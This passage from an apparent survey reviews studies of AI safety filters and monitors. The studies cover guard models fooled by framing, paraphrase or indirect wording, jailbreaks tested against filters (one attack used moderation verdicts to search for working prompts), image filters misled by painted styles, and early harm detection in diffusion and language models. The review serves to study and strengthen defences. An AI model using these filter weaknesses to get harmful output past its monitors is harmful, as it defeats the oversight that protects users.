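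Framing changed few of the verdicts from most of the other judges. The refusal that misled GPT-4o-mini changed 0.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts. No framing changed more than 1.2% of the verdicts from gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, an OpenAI guard model that reasons before it answers, which is less than its own inconsistency. The surface claim is therefore true of some classifiers and close to false of others.

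The largest effects are also open to a reasonable objection. A preface about an accredited course adds a claim about purpose as well as changing the tone, and a classifier might be right to give purpose some weight. Zhou and colleagues therefore separated the framings that add a claim from those that add only tone. The tone-only framings changed 2.1% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts and 1.7% of Llama Guard 4's, against 6.2% and 5.3% for the framings that add a claim. The tone-only effect is small, though still several times the noise.

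Some framings improved detection. When a moralising paragraph followed the harmful text, Llama Guard 4 flagged 16 harmful answers it had previously missed and still flagged all those it had caught before. The effect of framing also depended on the subject. Under their worst framings, GPT-4o-mini and Llama Guard 4 made no new mistakes on malware and hacking, but they reversed 46% and 33% of their correct verdicts on disinformation, respectively. The researchers suggest that a framing sentence blends into prose more easily than into code.

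Judges that follow written instructions can be very easy to fix. GPT-4o-mini's original instructions were already to judge content and not tone, and they included a warning about answers that refuse and then help. Shorter instructions to check only for specific, usable harmful content cut the 19.9% to 1.7% with the same model and answers.

Two people checked a sample of 100 changed verdicts and confirmed that the judge was wrong in 90. In the other ten, the benchmark's own label was wrong. The answers came from four older models, though, and a length limit cut off about 60% of the answers mid-sentence. The chat models used as judges were their makers' small or mid-sized versions, so larger ones may do better.

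### Rewriting the whole answer

Adding a sentence leaves the original text intact, but it is a narrow test. A paraphrase changes every sentence, so the experimenter has to show that the meaning stayed the same.

Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, had a language model write several paraphrases of each answer to a set of prompts about social groups. Six guard models scored every version from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe), with 0.5 as the boundary. Among answers that a guard first scored as clearly unsafe (0.25 or less), 36% to 75% had at least one paraphrase that it scored as safe, depending on the guard. Among answers first scored as clearly safe (0.75 or more), fewer than 1% had a paraphrase that it scored as unsafe.

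These rates probably overstate reliance on wording. Each answer had several chances to cross the boundary, and values such as 50%, 60% and 75% suggest that some of the "clearly unsafe" groups were small. Some paraphrases also changed the meaning. The same small language model wrote the paraphrases and judged whether they were faithful. When Pinneri and Louizos compared its judgments with human ratings of other sentence pairs, only 64% of the pairs it accepted were close in meaning. A stricter setting raised this to 83% but accepted only 14.5% of the pairs that were close in meaning.

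In one of their examples, the original answer is "Don't let anyone in" and the paraphrase is "Prevent any unauthorized access". Llama Guard 3 8B gave the original a safety score of 0.21 and the paraphrase 0.90. But the paraphrase allows authorised people in and reads like ordinary security advice, so the higher score may well be correct.

Pinneri and Louizos also trained the guards to be more consistent. For each set of n paraphrases with safety scores p₁, …, pₙ, they chose a target p̂ and adjusted the guard to reduce

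L = (1/n) Σ |pᵢ − p̂|.

Using the average score as the target pushed the guards' safety scores upwards and slightly lowered their accuracy. A guard that leans towards "safe" changes its verdict less often without judging the content any better. The paper's alternative sets the target according to which way the scores are skewed. Suppose five paraphrases score 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.60 and 0.90. The average is 0.39, but most of the scores are low and the high ones form a tail, so the method takes the 25th percentile, 0.15. It takes the 75th percentile if the tail is on the low side, and the 40th if the spread is even.

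The share of answers whose verdict changed fell for all six guards, averaged over the three groups of answers (clearly unsafe, clearly safe and in between). It fell from 44.53% to 24.66% for Llama Guard 3 8B, and from 27.87% to 9.14% for the largest Granite Guardian model. Accuracy on a separate benchmark rose by one to three percentage points for five of the guards and was almost unchanged for the sixth.

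The researchers then tried styles the guards hadn't been trained on, including legal jargon and pirate talk. Every guard's verdicts became steadier on clearly unsafe answers, but three guards' verdicts became less steady on clearly safe ones.

Consistency is a weaker goal than accuracy, because the target comes from the guard's own scores. If a guard is wrong about most paraphrases of an answer, this training can make it wrong about all of them. ShieldGemma 9B changed its verdict about half as often after training, but its accuracy was still only 49%.

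### Indirect requests and training on both labels

The same weakness appears in guards that screen requests. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, used a language model to rewrite 647 harmful requests in indirect, direct and blunt wording while keeping the aim of each. Two model judges checked that the aim was unchanged, and two people confirmed this on a sample. With thresholds set so that each guard flagged 1% of ordinary requests, Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of the blunt versions and 15% of the indirect ones. WildGuard flagged 99% and 54%, and gpt-oss-safeguard-120B, the least affected guard, flagged 76% and 59%.

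Indirect requests might be milder, in which case the guards would be right to let more of them through. To test this, Karne looked at 344 requests that the language model Gemma-4-31B refused when they were blunt but answered in a softer version. Two graders compared the answers with the original request, and for 86% of these requests both rated at least one answer harmful. An output filter might still have caught those answers, but this experiment didn't test that.

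Another experiment changed a guard's activations and left the wording alone. Using only harmless requests, Karne measured the average difference in the guard's activations between indirect and blunt versions of the same request. Adding that difference to the activations for harmful indirect requests raised the share that Qwen3Guard flagged from 26% to 96%. The added difference came from harmless requests, so the guard was apparently treating bluntness itself as a sign of harm. This is one intervention on one guard. Probes of the protected model's activations had a similar blind spot.

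Karne then retrained Qwen3Guard on different mixtures of examples. The recall column covers indirect requests that Gemma answered, and the last two columns show false-positive rates.

| Training examples | Recall | Harmless indirect requests | Harmless requests with alarming words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original guard) | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% |
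| Harmful requests at all three levels | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| Harmful and harmless requests at all three levels | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% |

When only the harmful examples included indirect wording, the guard learned to treat indirect wording itself as suspicious. Adding harmless requests with the same range of wording mostly removed that error. The guard still raised false alarms on questions such as how to kill a computer process. Adding further harmless examples with alarming words, and penalizing changes to the scores of harmless text, halved the rate of these false alarms to 4.8%.

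Adding the wrong kind of training data made the guard worse. Karne added 1,350 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, a common remedy for false alarms. When the harmful examples appeared only in their original wording, recall fell to 4%, because the guard had learned to treat this indirect style as safe. The refusal experiment has the same explanation. When a style appears under only one label, the guard learns to use it as a shortcut for that label, and the remedy is to include examples of the style under both labels.

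### What filters catch when they check both ends

These experiments are designed to find weak points, and a filter with weak points may still stop most attacks. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten published jailbreak methods on seven language models, using 417 harmful requests and six filters. Five of the filters checked both the request and the answer, and an attack had to pass both checks to get through.

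The middle column below shows their results averaged over the 61 combinations of attack and model. The last column shows the share of harmless requests that each filter flagged.

| Filter | Attacks caught at either stage | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model | about 98% | 14% |
| PromptGuard | about 97% | 100% |
| Llama Guard | about 85% | 6% |
| InjecGuard | about 69% | 6% |
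| OpenAI's moderation service | about 66% | 5% |
| GradSafe (checks requests only) | about 45% | 12% |

PromptGuard's result means little because it also flagged every harmless request. Llama Guard and o3 did much better than one might expect from the refusal and framing experiments. Xin and colleagues conclude that at least one filter can detect nearly every jailbreak they tried, and that earlier studies overstated the danger by testing models without filters.

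However, much of this success came from checking the request. The answer check alone is easiest to judge on Mistral-7B, because four of the attacks worked at least 94% of the time on that model, so nearly every answer to them was harmful. Of those answers, o3 caught 86% to 99%, Llama Guard 69% to 99%, and OpenAI's moderation service 34% to 94%.

A high catch rate is also compatible with the surface claim. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced?*, point out that a filter may block an attack because of its content or because of its unusual form. The catch rate is the same either way, but a filter that reacts to form would fail when the form changed. Their tests of two guards found little sign of blocking based on form alone. But Xin and colleagues found false alarms that look like reactions to words, including one on a request for a history of bomb technology.

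Most of the ten attacks were also designed to get past a model's training rather than a filter. In a small follow-up, Xin and colleagues let one attack method use the verdicts of OpenAI's moderation service while it searched for a prompt that worked. With the filter in place, its success rate against Mistral-7B rose from 28.4% to 88.3%, compared with 97.6% without a filter. The filter made the search take about 70% more rounds on average but stopped few attempts.

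## Image generators: restyled pictures and detection during denoising

Image filters can make the same kind of mistake as text filters. A photograph and an oil painting may show the same assault, but a filter trained mostly on photographs may flag only the photograph. Image generators are also better suited to early checks than language models are. A diffusion model works on the whole picture at every step, so a monitor can look for harm anywhere in it long before the final step.

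### Comparing a picture with a list of concepts

Many image filters use CLIP, a pair of neural networks that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. One network turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the other does the same for text. If a picture and a phrase have related meanings, their embeddings point in similar directions. A filter can measure this with the cosine similarity:

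cos(u, c) = (u · c) / (‖u‖ ‖c‖).

Here u is the picture's embedding and c is the stored embedding of a forbidden concept. The filter blocks the picture if the similarity is above the threshold for any concept on its list.

Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show how a change of style could get an image past the filter. Suppose c = (4, 3) and the threshold is 0.9. A photograph with u = (3, 4) scores 24/25 = 0.96, so the filter blocks it. An oil-painted version of the same scene with u = (7, 24) scores 100/125 = 0.80 and passes.

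Early versions of Stable Diffusion, a popular open image generator, came with a filter of this kind. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) counts 20 concepts in it, including "nude" and "porn". The filter's published code divides them into 17 main concepts and three "special care" concepts. When a picture matches a special care concept, the filter becomes slightly stricter. Other filters are classifiers trained on labelled images, or vision-language models, which read a picture together with written instructions.

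### Photographs, AI-generated pictures and oil paintings

Qu and colleagues tested eight image classifiers on 10,146 images. About half came from LAION-5B, a collection of web images, and half from Lexica, a gallery of AI-generated pictures. The images covered 11 kinds of unsafe content, such as violence, hate and self-harm. Two of the researchers judged each image, and a third settled disagreements. Their agreement was only moderate, at 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

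The table gives some of the F1 scores.

| Classifier | Unsafe content | Real-world images | AI-generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's filter | Sexual | 0.833 | 0.727 |
| NSFW_Detector | Sexual | 0.783 | 0.678 |
| NudeNet | Sexual | 0.650 | 0.596 |
| MultiHeaded | Sexual | 0.692 | 0.815 |
| Q16 | Violence | 0.693 | 0.612 |
| GPT-4V | Violence | 0.774 | 0.712 |
| GPT-4V | All 11 kinds | 0.712 | 0.707 |
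| LLaVA | All 11 kinds | 0.426 | 0.634 |

Training data explains part of the pattern. NSFW_Detector, NudeNet and Q16 were trained on real-world images, and MultiHeaded on AI-generated ones. Each did better on the kind of image it was trained on, though not in every category. Q16, for instance, scored 0.836 on shocking AI-generated images and 0.630 on shocking real-world ones.

When the researchers grouped the mistakes, they found that many of the AI-generated images showed nudity or fighting in an artistic style, and many combined several small pictures in a grid. But the two collections also differ in subject matter, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of style.

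Qu and colleagues therefore restyled the same pictures. They started with 40 realistic unsafe images, half sexual and half violent, that the classifiers had flagged correctly. They used an image generator to repaint each one as an oil painting at six strengths, and separately arranged each one in grids of three sizes. They checked the results by hand and removed cases where the edit had changed the content, which left 17 originals with 153 variations. NudeNet, NSFW_Detector and Q16 generally became less accurate as the painted style became stronger and as the grids became larger.

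This is direct evidence for the surface claim, but it is weak. Seventeen pictures are very few, and the classifiers had got all the originals right, so accuracy could only stay the same or fall. The repainting also altered small details and textures, so style may not be the only cause. More than half of the originals were eliminated because their content had changed, which shows how hard it is to restyle a picture without changing anything else.

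The remedies resemble those for text. The researchers trained their own classifier, PerspectiveVision, on many AI-generated images as well as real ones, and it did better than the other classifiers on five outside datasets. Defining the unsafe content in the instructions also helped GPT-4V, an OpenAI vision model from 2023. Its F1 was 0.61 when the researchers only asked whether an image was safe, and 0.68 and 0.71 with instructions that included definitions.

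### When style is part of the rule

A filter isn't always wrong to classify a picture differently after it has been restyled. Qu and colleagues counted unsafe content as unsafe in any form, but they acknowledge that whether this should apply to art is an open question.

Whether style matters when judging nudity depends on the policy. In *FLOWGUARD*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) gave two vision-language models a policy that forbids explicit nudity and strongly suggestive images but allows non-explicit artistic content. Such a policy could forbid a suggestive photograph but allow a painting of the same pose, so NudeNet's lower accuracy on oil paintings might partly reflect a reasonable distinction between photographs and art.

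Other rules depend less on a picture's style. *InGuard* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts any amount of visible blood as gore, so painted blood breaks the rule just as photographed blood does. But its rule on protected cartoon characters covers only pictures that closely match the character's classic appearance, so a drawing of SpongeBob in a very different style might fall outside it.

Sometimes the style itself is forbidden. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SafeRedir*, tried to stop a generator from imitating Van Gogh. Under such a ban, restyling an ordinary photograph of a field to look like a Van Gogh painting creates the violation.

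A fair test of the surface claim therefore needs content that the policy treats the same way in both styles. In the oil-painting experiment, the violent images come closer to meeting this requirement than the sexual ones, but Q16 is the only one of the three classifiers that covers violence.

### Estimating the finished picture from a noisy one

Diffusion models learn by removing noise that their developers have added to real images. Write z₀ for the clean latent and ε for random noise. At a given step, the noisy latent is

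z_t = √a_t · z₀ + √(1 − a_t) · ε,

where a_t is the share of the signal that remains. If a_t = 0.04, the signal has a weight of 0.2 and the noise a weight of about 0.98. Decoded into pixels, such a latent would look like static.

Call the model's prediction of the noise ε̂. Putting ε̂ in place of ε and solving for z₀ gives an estimate of the clean latent:

ẑ₀ = (z_t − √(1 − a_t) · ε̂) / √a_t.

In words, subtract the predicted noise, scaled by its weight, and divide by the weight of the signal.

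Suppose one number in the clean latent is 1.5 and the noise at that position is 1. With a_t = 0.04, the noisy value is 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.98 × 1 = 1.28. If the model predicts the noise exactly, the estimate is (1.28 − 0.98) / 0.2 = 1.5. If it predicts 0.9 instead, the estimate is (1.28 − 0.882) / 0.2 = 1.99. Because of the division by 0.2, an error of 0.1 in the predicted noise becomes an error of 0.49 in the estimate. Later in denoising, when a_t = 0.81, the same error would change the estimate by only about 0.05.

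Early estimates are also blurred, because many different pictures could have produced the same noisy latent and the model's prediction tends towards an average of them.

Newer generators often use a related method called flow matching, in which the model predicts the direction from noise to picture. Wang and colleagues write the noisy latent as x_t = t · x₁ + (1 − t) · x₀, where x₀ is the noise, x₁ is the clean latent and t runs from 0 to 1. The direction is v = x₁ − x₀, so the estimate of x₁ is x_t + (1 − t) · v. The model has already computed v, so this estimate takes almost no extra computation.

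### How early the content is fixed

The prompt alone usually doesn't settle whether an image will be harmful. Liu, Zhang and Long (2025), in *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems*, generated ten images from each prompt, each from different random noise. In their own dataset, 54% of the images were unsafe, but 90% of the prompts produced at least one unsafe image. For I2P, a collection of 4,703 risky prompts that real users wrote, the figures were 32% and 83%.

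With many common sampling methods, all the randomness comes from the starting noise, so once the system has drawn that noise, the model and prompt determine every later step. Any harm is then settled before denoising begins, but only in the trivial sense that running the generator to the end would reveal it. The practical question is how early a monitor can detect the harm using much less computation than a full run.

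An example from Liu, Zhang and Long suggests that the first steps matter a great deal. They used a prompt about a girl covered in blood for the first step and one about a dog on grass for all the remaining steps, and the finished picture still contained blood. This is a single example, and a proper measurement would switch prompts at many steps, for many pictures, and count how often the original content remained.

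### What the detectors read

Five research groups have built detectors that can stop a generator partway through. They differ mainly in how close their signal is to the prompt or the picture.

*Seeing It Before It Happens* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector, IGD, that feeds the generator's predicted noise ε̂ to a small neural network after 5 of 50 denoising steps. The generator predicts the noise using the prompt, so the prompt shapes this signal from the first step.

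The CSTI detector, which Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe in *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, is even more closely tied to the prompt. Many generators make two predictions at each step, one with the prompt and one without it, and then exaggerate the difference:

ε̃ = ε̂(no prompt) + γ · [ε̂(prompt) − ε̂(no prompt)].

This is called classifier-free guidance, and γ is often about 7.5. CSTI is a probe that measures what the prompt adds to the computation. It subtracts the network's activations in one run from those in the other, summarises the differences at steps 5, 10 and 15, and passes the summary to a linear classifier.

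Liu, Zhang and Long's detector, Wukong, reads features inside the denoising network at step 10. It compares them with words for seven kinds of unsafe content and reuses the part of the network that links words in the prompt to regions of the picture.

FlowGuard and InGuard try to check the picture itself. FlowGuard, by Yang, Pan and colleagues, uses a simple linear formula to turn the noisy latent into a small, rough image, filters out the finest detail to reduce noise, and passes the result to an image classifier. InGuard's detector instead uses an estimate of the clean latent.

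| Detector | Signal | Decision point | Main result | Saved when it stops a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IGD | Predicted noise | Step 5 of 50 | 92.5% accuracy | 90% of steps |
| Wukong | Features inside the denoising network | Step 10, usually of 50 | AUROC of 0.88 to 0.95 on three datasets | About 80% of steps |
| CSTI | The prompt's effect on activations | Step 15 of 50 | 92% to 96% recall at a 5% false-positive rate | 61% to 72% of the time |
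| FlowGuard | A rough image from the noisy latent | Step 20 of 50 | F1 of 0.86 to 0.90 on generators seen in training, 0.74 to 0.88 on others | 60% of steps |
| InGuard | The clean-latent estimate | 44% to 50% of the way through | F1 0.3 to 1.7 points below a filter on finished images | 50% to 56% of steps |

These results come from different data and measures, so they can't be used to rank the detectors. A detector saves denoising work only on the pictures it stops. If it stops one request in 100 halfway through, the provider saves about 0.5% of all denoising work, minus the computation needed to run the detector on every request.

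### Why early latents looked useless in one study

Liu, Chen and colleagues seem to contradict these results. They trained one detector on the noisy latent alone, and it was about 50% accurate in the early steps, no better than guessing. IGD, by contrast, reported 91% accuracy on ordinary risky prompts at step 5 of 50.

Most of the conflict arises because the signals differ. A generator starts from random noise that is unrelated to the prompt, so nobody could use that noise to tell unsafe cases from safe ones in a test where only the prompts differ. The predicted noise at the same step does depend on the prompt, because the network uses the prompt to compute it. IGD's success at step 5 therefore doesn't require recognisable content in the latent.

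Liu, Chen and colleagues' own comparison fits this explanation. The latent helped their detectors, but the text helped more. On a standard set of unsafe prompts, the detectors succeeded 67% of the time with the latent alone, 89% with the text alone and 99.5% with both, averaged over all steps. On prompts designed to get past safeguards, the figures were 42%, 52% and 64%. Adding the step number raised the last figure to 75%.

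They also report that the latent-only detector was right at one or more steps for at least 90% of the prompts. That figure means little by itself, because random guessing at each of 50 steps would almost certainly be right at least once, and would also flag almost every harmless picture.

Detection accuracy also depends on the denoising step. FlowGuard checks the noisy latent without using the prompt and makes its main decision at step 20. Its F1 rose from about 0.75 at the earliest steps tested to 0.95 near the end. On test sets where about half the images are unsafe, flagging every image gives an F1 of about 0.67, so the earliest results are only modestly better than that baseline.

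Step numbers aren't comparable across generators. Four of the five generators in the InGuard study finish in 9 or 10 steps, so each step removes far more noise than a step in a 50-step run. In Z-Image-Turbo, one of those four, the clean-latent estimate showed a recognisable scene by the third or fourth step, when the latent itself still looked noisy.

Li, Wu and colleagues found large differences between generators when they retested IGD and Wukong at a 5% false-positive rate. IGD's average recall was 91% on Stable Diffusion 1.4 but 76% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. On one set of adversarial prompts for the Z-Image generator, IGD caught 37% and Wukong caught 96%. The researchers had to adapt some of the older methods to newer kinds of generator, which may explain part of the drop.

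The two studies also differ in their data. Liu, Chen and colleagues trained on pairs of prompts that were the same except for the unsafe concept. Yang, Shi and colleagues took their unsafe prompts from I2P and their safe ones from MSCOCO, a dataset of everyday photographs with captions. Users of an AI art gallery wrote the I2P prompts, so the two groups probably differ in subject, length and artistic style as well as in safety. A detector could score well just by telling art prompts from photo captions.

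IGD's accuracy across denoising steps gives some reason to suspect this. It was 91% at step 5, fell to 81% at step 15 and rose to 90% at step 50. A detector that recognised what the picture showed should have improved as the picture became clearer.

Harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones are a harder test. Li, Wu and colleagues tested detectors with 1,600 such prompts on two generators, after adapting each trainable detector with 200 similar examples. IGD wrongly flagged about 16%, Wukong 18% to 20%, and CSTI 5% to 8%. So the early signals contain information about safety, but tests with easy harmless prompts make them look more precise than they are.

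### Who decided which pictures were unsafe

A detector's score depends on whether the labels come from the prompts or the pictures. For IGD and CSTI, a case counts as unsafe if the prompt is risky, whether or not the picture is unsafe. Li, Wu and colleagues chose this definition because they want to stop risky requests even when the resulting picture is safe. But on the generator that Liu, Zhang and Long used, only about a third of the pictures from I2P prompts were unsafe. A detector with perfect recall under this definition would stop many acceptable pictures, and its score would measure how well it recognises risky requests, which an input filter might do before the first denoising step.

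The other three detectors have labels for the finished pictures:

- For Wukong, the vision-language model GPT-4o-mini labelled each picture, with OpenAI's moderation model as a second opinion. The researchers checked about 10% by hand, mostly cases where the two disagreed.
- For InGuard, another vision-language model, Qwen3.7-Plus, supplied the labels. A manual check of about 1,000 found more than 98% of them correct.
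- For FlowGuard, a model labelled the training pictures and people labelled the test pictures.

If the labels come from a model that looks at finished pictures, a test can show that an early detector is faster, but not that it catches more harm than that model. Suppose 100 pictures are harmful and the labelling model misses 10 of them. An early detector that catches all 100 would be marked down for 10 false alarms, while an exact copy of the labelling model would get a perfect score. Many studies of early detection in text have the same problem.

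FlowGuard's human labels avoid that flaw, but its main comparison has another. Yang, Pan and colleagues gave the rival classifiers, which were built for finished pictures, the same rough images from step 20. One of them flagged every image as unsafe. FlowGuard's advantage of more than 30% in F1 therefore shows that ordinary filters fail on noisy images, but not that FlowGuard would do better than an ordinary filter on the finished picture.

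The InGuard study has the fairest comparison because Wang and colleagues trained two detectors with the same kind of network and the same number of safety examples. One was given finished pictures, and the other was given clean-latent estimates from about halfway through denoising. The halfway detector had a slightly lower F1 on all five generators, including 92.9% against 93.1% with Z-Image-Turbo and 89.6% against 91.3% with InternVL-U. It also interfered with slightly more harmless requests on all five. These gaps are no larger than the possible error in the labels, so the two detectors may be about equally good. There is no sign that the halfway detector catches harm that the other one misses.

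The full InGuard system disturbed 2.6% to 4.5% of harmless requests, compared with 9.3% to 10.6% for a conventional pair of filters, and was at least as safe. But besides detecting harm early, it uses a different prompt classifier, blocks fewer prompts outright and edits risky prompts so that they produce acceptable pictures. Wang and colleagues say that their comparison can't separate the effects of these parts, so the improvement isn't evidence for early detection.

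A good filter on finished pictures is probably hard to beat at detecting nudity or blood, because the finished picture shows everything the user will see. An early monitor has a real advantage only when the harm depends on something outside the picture, such as a request that names a real person the user wants to embarrass, and an exchange classifier would have that information too.

### Restyled pictures and early detectors

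Several of these studies test whether their detectors can handle prompts with disguised wording. On three collections of such prompts, Wukong had an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.92, while OpenAI's moderation model, reading only the text, had 0.58 to 0.65. This is a clear advantage over input filters, but we can learn little from it about output filters, which never read the prompt and so can't be fooled by its wording.

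Restyling is a different challenge, because it changes the picture. The studies of FlowGuard, InGuard and CSTI do not test pictures whose style changes while the harmful content stays the same. Some early detectors might have the opposite weakness to NudeNet. IGD's safe training examples were captions of ordinary photographs and its unsafe ones were prompts from an art gallery, so it may have learned to treat an artistic style as a sign of harm.

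In a fairly simple experiment, researchers could generate each scene as a photograph and as an oil painting, ask people to label both versions under the policy, and discard scenes whose labels differ. They could then compare an early detector with a filter on the finished pictures, with both set to the same false-positive rate. If restyling hid more harm from the filter than from the detector, that would be evidence that the detector depends less on surface features.

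## Can harm be predicted before the answer is written?

Unlike an image generator, a language model never has a rough version of its whole output that a monitor could check early, so a monitor can predict later words only if the activations or the reasoning trace already contain information about them. The clearest evidence that they sometimes do comes from studies of models writing poetry.

### Planning a rhyme

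In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku finishes a rhyming couplet. They broke its activations down into features, which are patterns that usually correspond to a recognisable concept. In one example, the first line ended in "grab it" and the model's second line ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line.

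The researchers then changed these features to see whether the model used them. When they suppressed the features for "rabbit", the model wrote a line leading up to "habit" instead. In a sample of 25 poems, they added features for a new word at the line break, and the model ended the next line with that word 70% of the time. But they found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or the method may miss some features.

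Later studies disagree about how common this is. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count something as planning only if an internal representation causes a specific later word and shapes the words before it. For example, a model that plans to write "accountant" has to choose "an" over "a" first. They found more planning in the larger Qwen-3 models, but even those seldom planned far ahead when writing couplets.

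Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, consider planning universal. In models with as few as one billion parameters, they found that changing the activations at the end of the first line altered both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. But *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that Gemma-2-2B, which has about two billion parameters, solves the rhyming task by improvising.

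The methods may explain part of the conflict. A model can follow a rhyme that researchers insert into its activations even if it doesn't choose one at that point on its own. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) draws a related distinction between information that a probe can find and information that the model uses at that point. A safety monitor needs only the first kind, because it can use any reliable sign of coming harm. But a sign that the model doesn't use may become unreliable when the prompts change.

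The Anthropic study also includes a harmful answer that the model apparently didn't plan. A jailbreak hid the subject of the request, and the model spelled out a dangerous word piece by piece. The researchers found no sign that it represented the whole word before writing it. The model then began to give instructions. Partway through the sentence, there was still about a 30% chance that it would stop giving them. One word later, it was very likely to continue until the sentence or clause ended, and after that sentence it refused to say more. In this case the harm was settled only during writing, so the earlier activations would have given a monitor little evidence of it.

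### Predicting properties of a whole answer

A rhyme is a single word. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, looked for information about entire answers. They recorded a model's activations at the end of the prompt, let it answer, and trained a small neural network to predict something about the answer from those activations. They tried six properties:

- the answer's length
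- the number of steps in a maths solution
- which animal would appear in a story
- which option the model would choose after explaining its reasoning
- whether a multiple-choice answer would be correct
- whether the model's view of a statement would match the facts

The probes did better than guessing on all six properties, and also on other datasets for the same task. Within each family of models, larger ones were easier to predict. The researchers followed two of the properties through the answer. The probes' accuracy on these was high at the start, fell in the middle and rose again near the end. When asked to estimate the length of their own answers, the models did much worse than the probes.

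This evidence doesn't establish that the models plan their answers. A hard maths problem needs more steps than an easy one, and a reader can tell that from the problem alone. The models always picked the most probable next token, so the prompt determined the entire answer. With random sampling, some of these properties would vary from one answer to the next. Dong and colleagues say they don't know whether the information influences what the model writes.

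The same doubt applies to harm. A probe that predicts a harmful answer from the prompt may simply have recognised a harmful request.

### Cutting the reasoning short

Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, tested early prediction on harm itself. They used five open reasoning models and three benchmarks of harmful requests, and built their data in five steps:

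1. The model reads a harmful request and writes a full reasoning trace.
2. The researchers keep only the first sentence of the trace, then the first two, and so on.
3. After each shortened trace, the model writes a final answer, as if it had stopped thinking there.
4. The benchmark's own automatic judge labels that answer safe or unsafe.
5. A linear probe learns to predict the label from the activations at the last token of the shortened trace.

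Chan and colleagues cut the reasoning off and collected one answer instead of many full completions, so their results don't measure q(t), the share of completions from a given point that are harmful.

Their F1 scores are for safe answers, which were the rarer kind, so a high score means the probe was good at recognising when a refusal was coming. The table compares the probe's scores with the best scores from any method that read the text of the trace. The last two columns give the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all thresholds.

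| Model | Benchmark | F1, probe | F1, best text method | Area, probe | Area, best text method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B | StrongReject | 69.1 | 52.1 | 73.3 | 58.7 |
| s1.1-7B | SORRY-Bench | 71.1 | 52.0 | 78.8 | 58.2 |
| s1.1-7B | HarmBench | 73.7 | 65.0 | 82.9 | 73.3 |
| s1.1-14B | StrongReject | 54.8 | 46.8 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| s1.1-32B | StrongReject | 75.1 | 66.6 | 83.1 | 76.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | StrongReject | 56.3 | 44.0 | 52.7 | 53.2 |
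| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | StrongReject | 58.0 | 52.4 | 54.2 | 61.1 |

The probe had the highest F1 every time, but on the two R1 models a text method had a larger area under the precision-recall curve. F1 depends on the threshold, so on those models the text method may have ranked the cases at least as well and had a lower F1 only because its threshold was poor.

The comparison was also uneven. Only one of the text methods in the table, a classifier called ModernBERT, had been trained on the same prediction task as the probe. GPT-4.1-nano had only instructions, and the others were judges built to grade finished answers. In a smaller but fairer test with 60 cases, the larger GPT-4.1 received the same 100 training examples as the probe and still did worse. Seven graduate students also did worse than the probe, and those who had studied the training examples did worse than those who hadn't. They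 said afterwards that they had focused on irrelevant cues such as the length of the trace.

The researchers tested how far ahead the probe could predict the answer by giving it only the first part of a trace. After 30 to 40 sentences, it predicted answers 50 sentences later with an F1 of about 50 to 60. After five sentences or fewer, its F1 for distant answers was 35 to 40. In another test, F1 rose steadily from about 50 with none of the trace to between 75 and 80 with all of it. Chan and colleagues conclude that a monitor needs about half of the trace for a reliable prediction.

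The probe scored 50 with none of the trace, while random guessing scored 27 in the main test on the same benchmark. Nearly half of the probe's improvement over guessing was therefore available before the model had done any reasoning. The researchers suggest that the decision is largely settled early and that later sentences elaborate on it. But it's also possible that the probe mostly distinguishes requests the model almost always refuses from those it almost never refuses.

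One way to separate the two explanations is to compare different traces for the same request. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for correct and incorrect answers. After 48 tokens of reasoning, the activations predicted correctness with an AUROC of about 0.76, compared with 0.641 for word frequencies. A different predictor based on the visible text did about as well as the activations when the questions differed. But some signal remained between two answers to the same question, which the question alone can't explain. A study of harm could make the same comparison.

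### From the first words of the answer

Three studies from 2026 examine the model from the point where it starts to answer. *ForeSight* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the activations just after an answer's first token to predict whether the answer will be harmful. It selects the activations that best separate harmful from harmless cases and groups those that rise and fall together. In one test, this reduced 92,160 numbers to 648, which a small classifier then used to make the prediction.

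The method had an F1 of 78.5, averaged over the harmful and harmless classes, on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to the HarmEval benchmark. The best text-based alternative, which used the request and the first ten tokens of the answer, had 70.0. The method had the highest F1 in nine of the ten pairings of two models with five benchmarks.

Some of these results rest on very little data. On HarmEval, the F1 for Qwen3-8B was 83.1, but the published scores imply that the test contained 94 answers and that only one was harmful. On the same benchmark, the only text classifier that Wang and colleagues trained on the task got exactly the scores it would have got by labelling every answer harmless. The method's average F1 on Llama fell to between 42 and 59 on datasets outside its training.

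Wang and colleagues also changed the activations after the first token to see whether this would change the answers. Pushing the activations away from the harmful direction lowered the share of harmful answers from 79% to 70%. The same kind of push in a random direction lowered it to 74%, so about half of the effect did not depend on the direction the method had found.

The monitor in *AERIC* (2026) tries to detect harm that is implicit, such as bad medical advice in a kind tone. At each token t it computes

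g = f − αc + βr.

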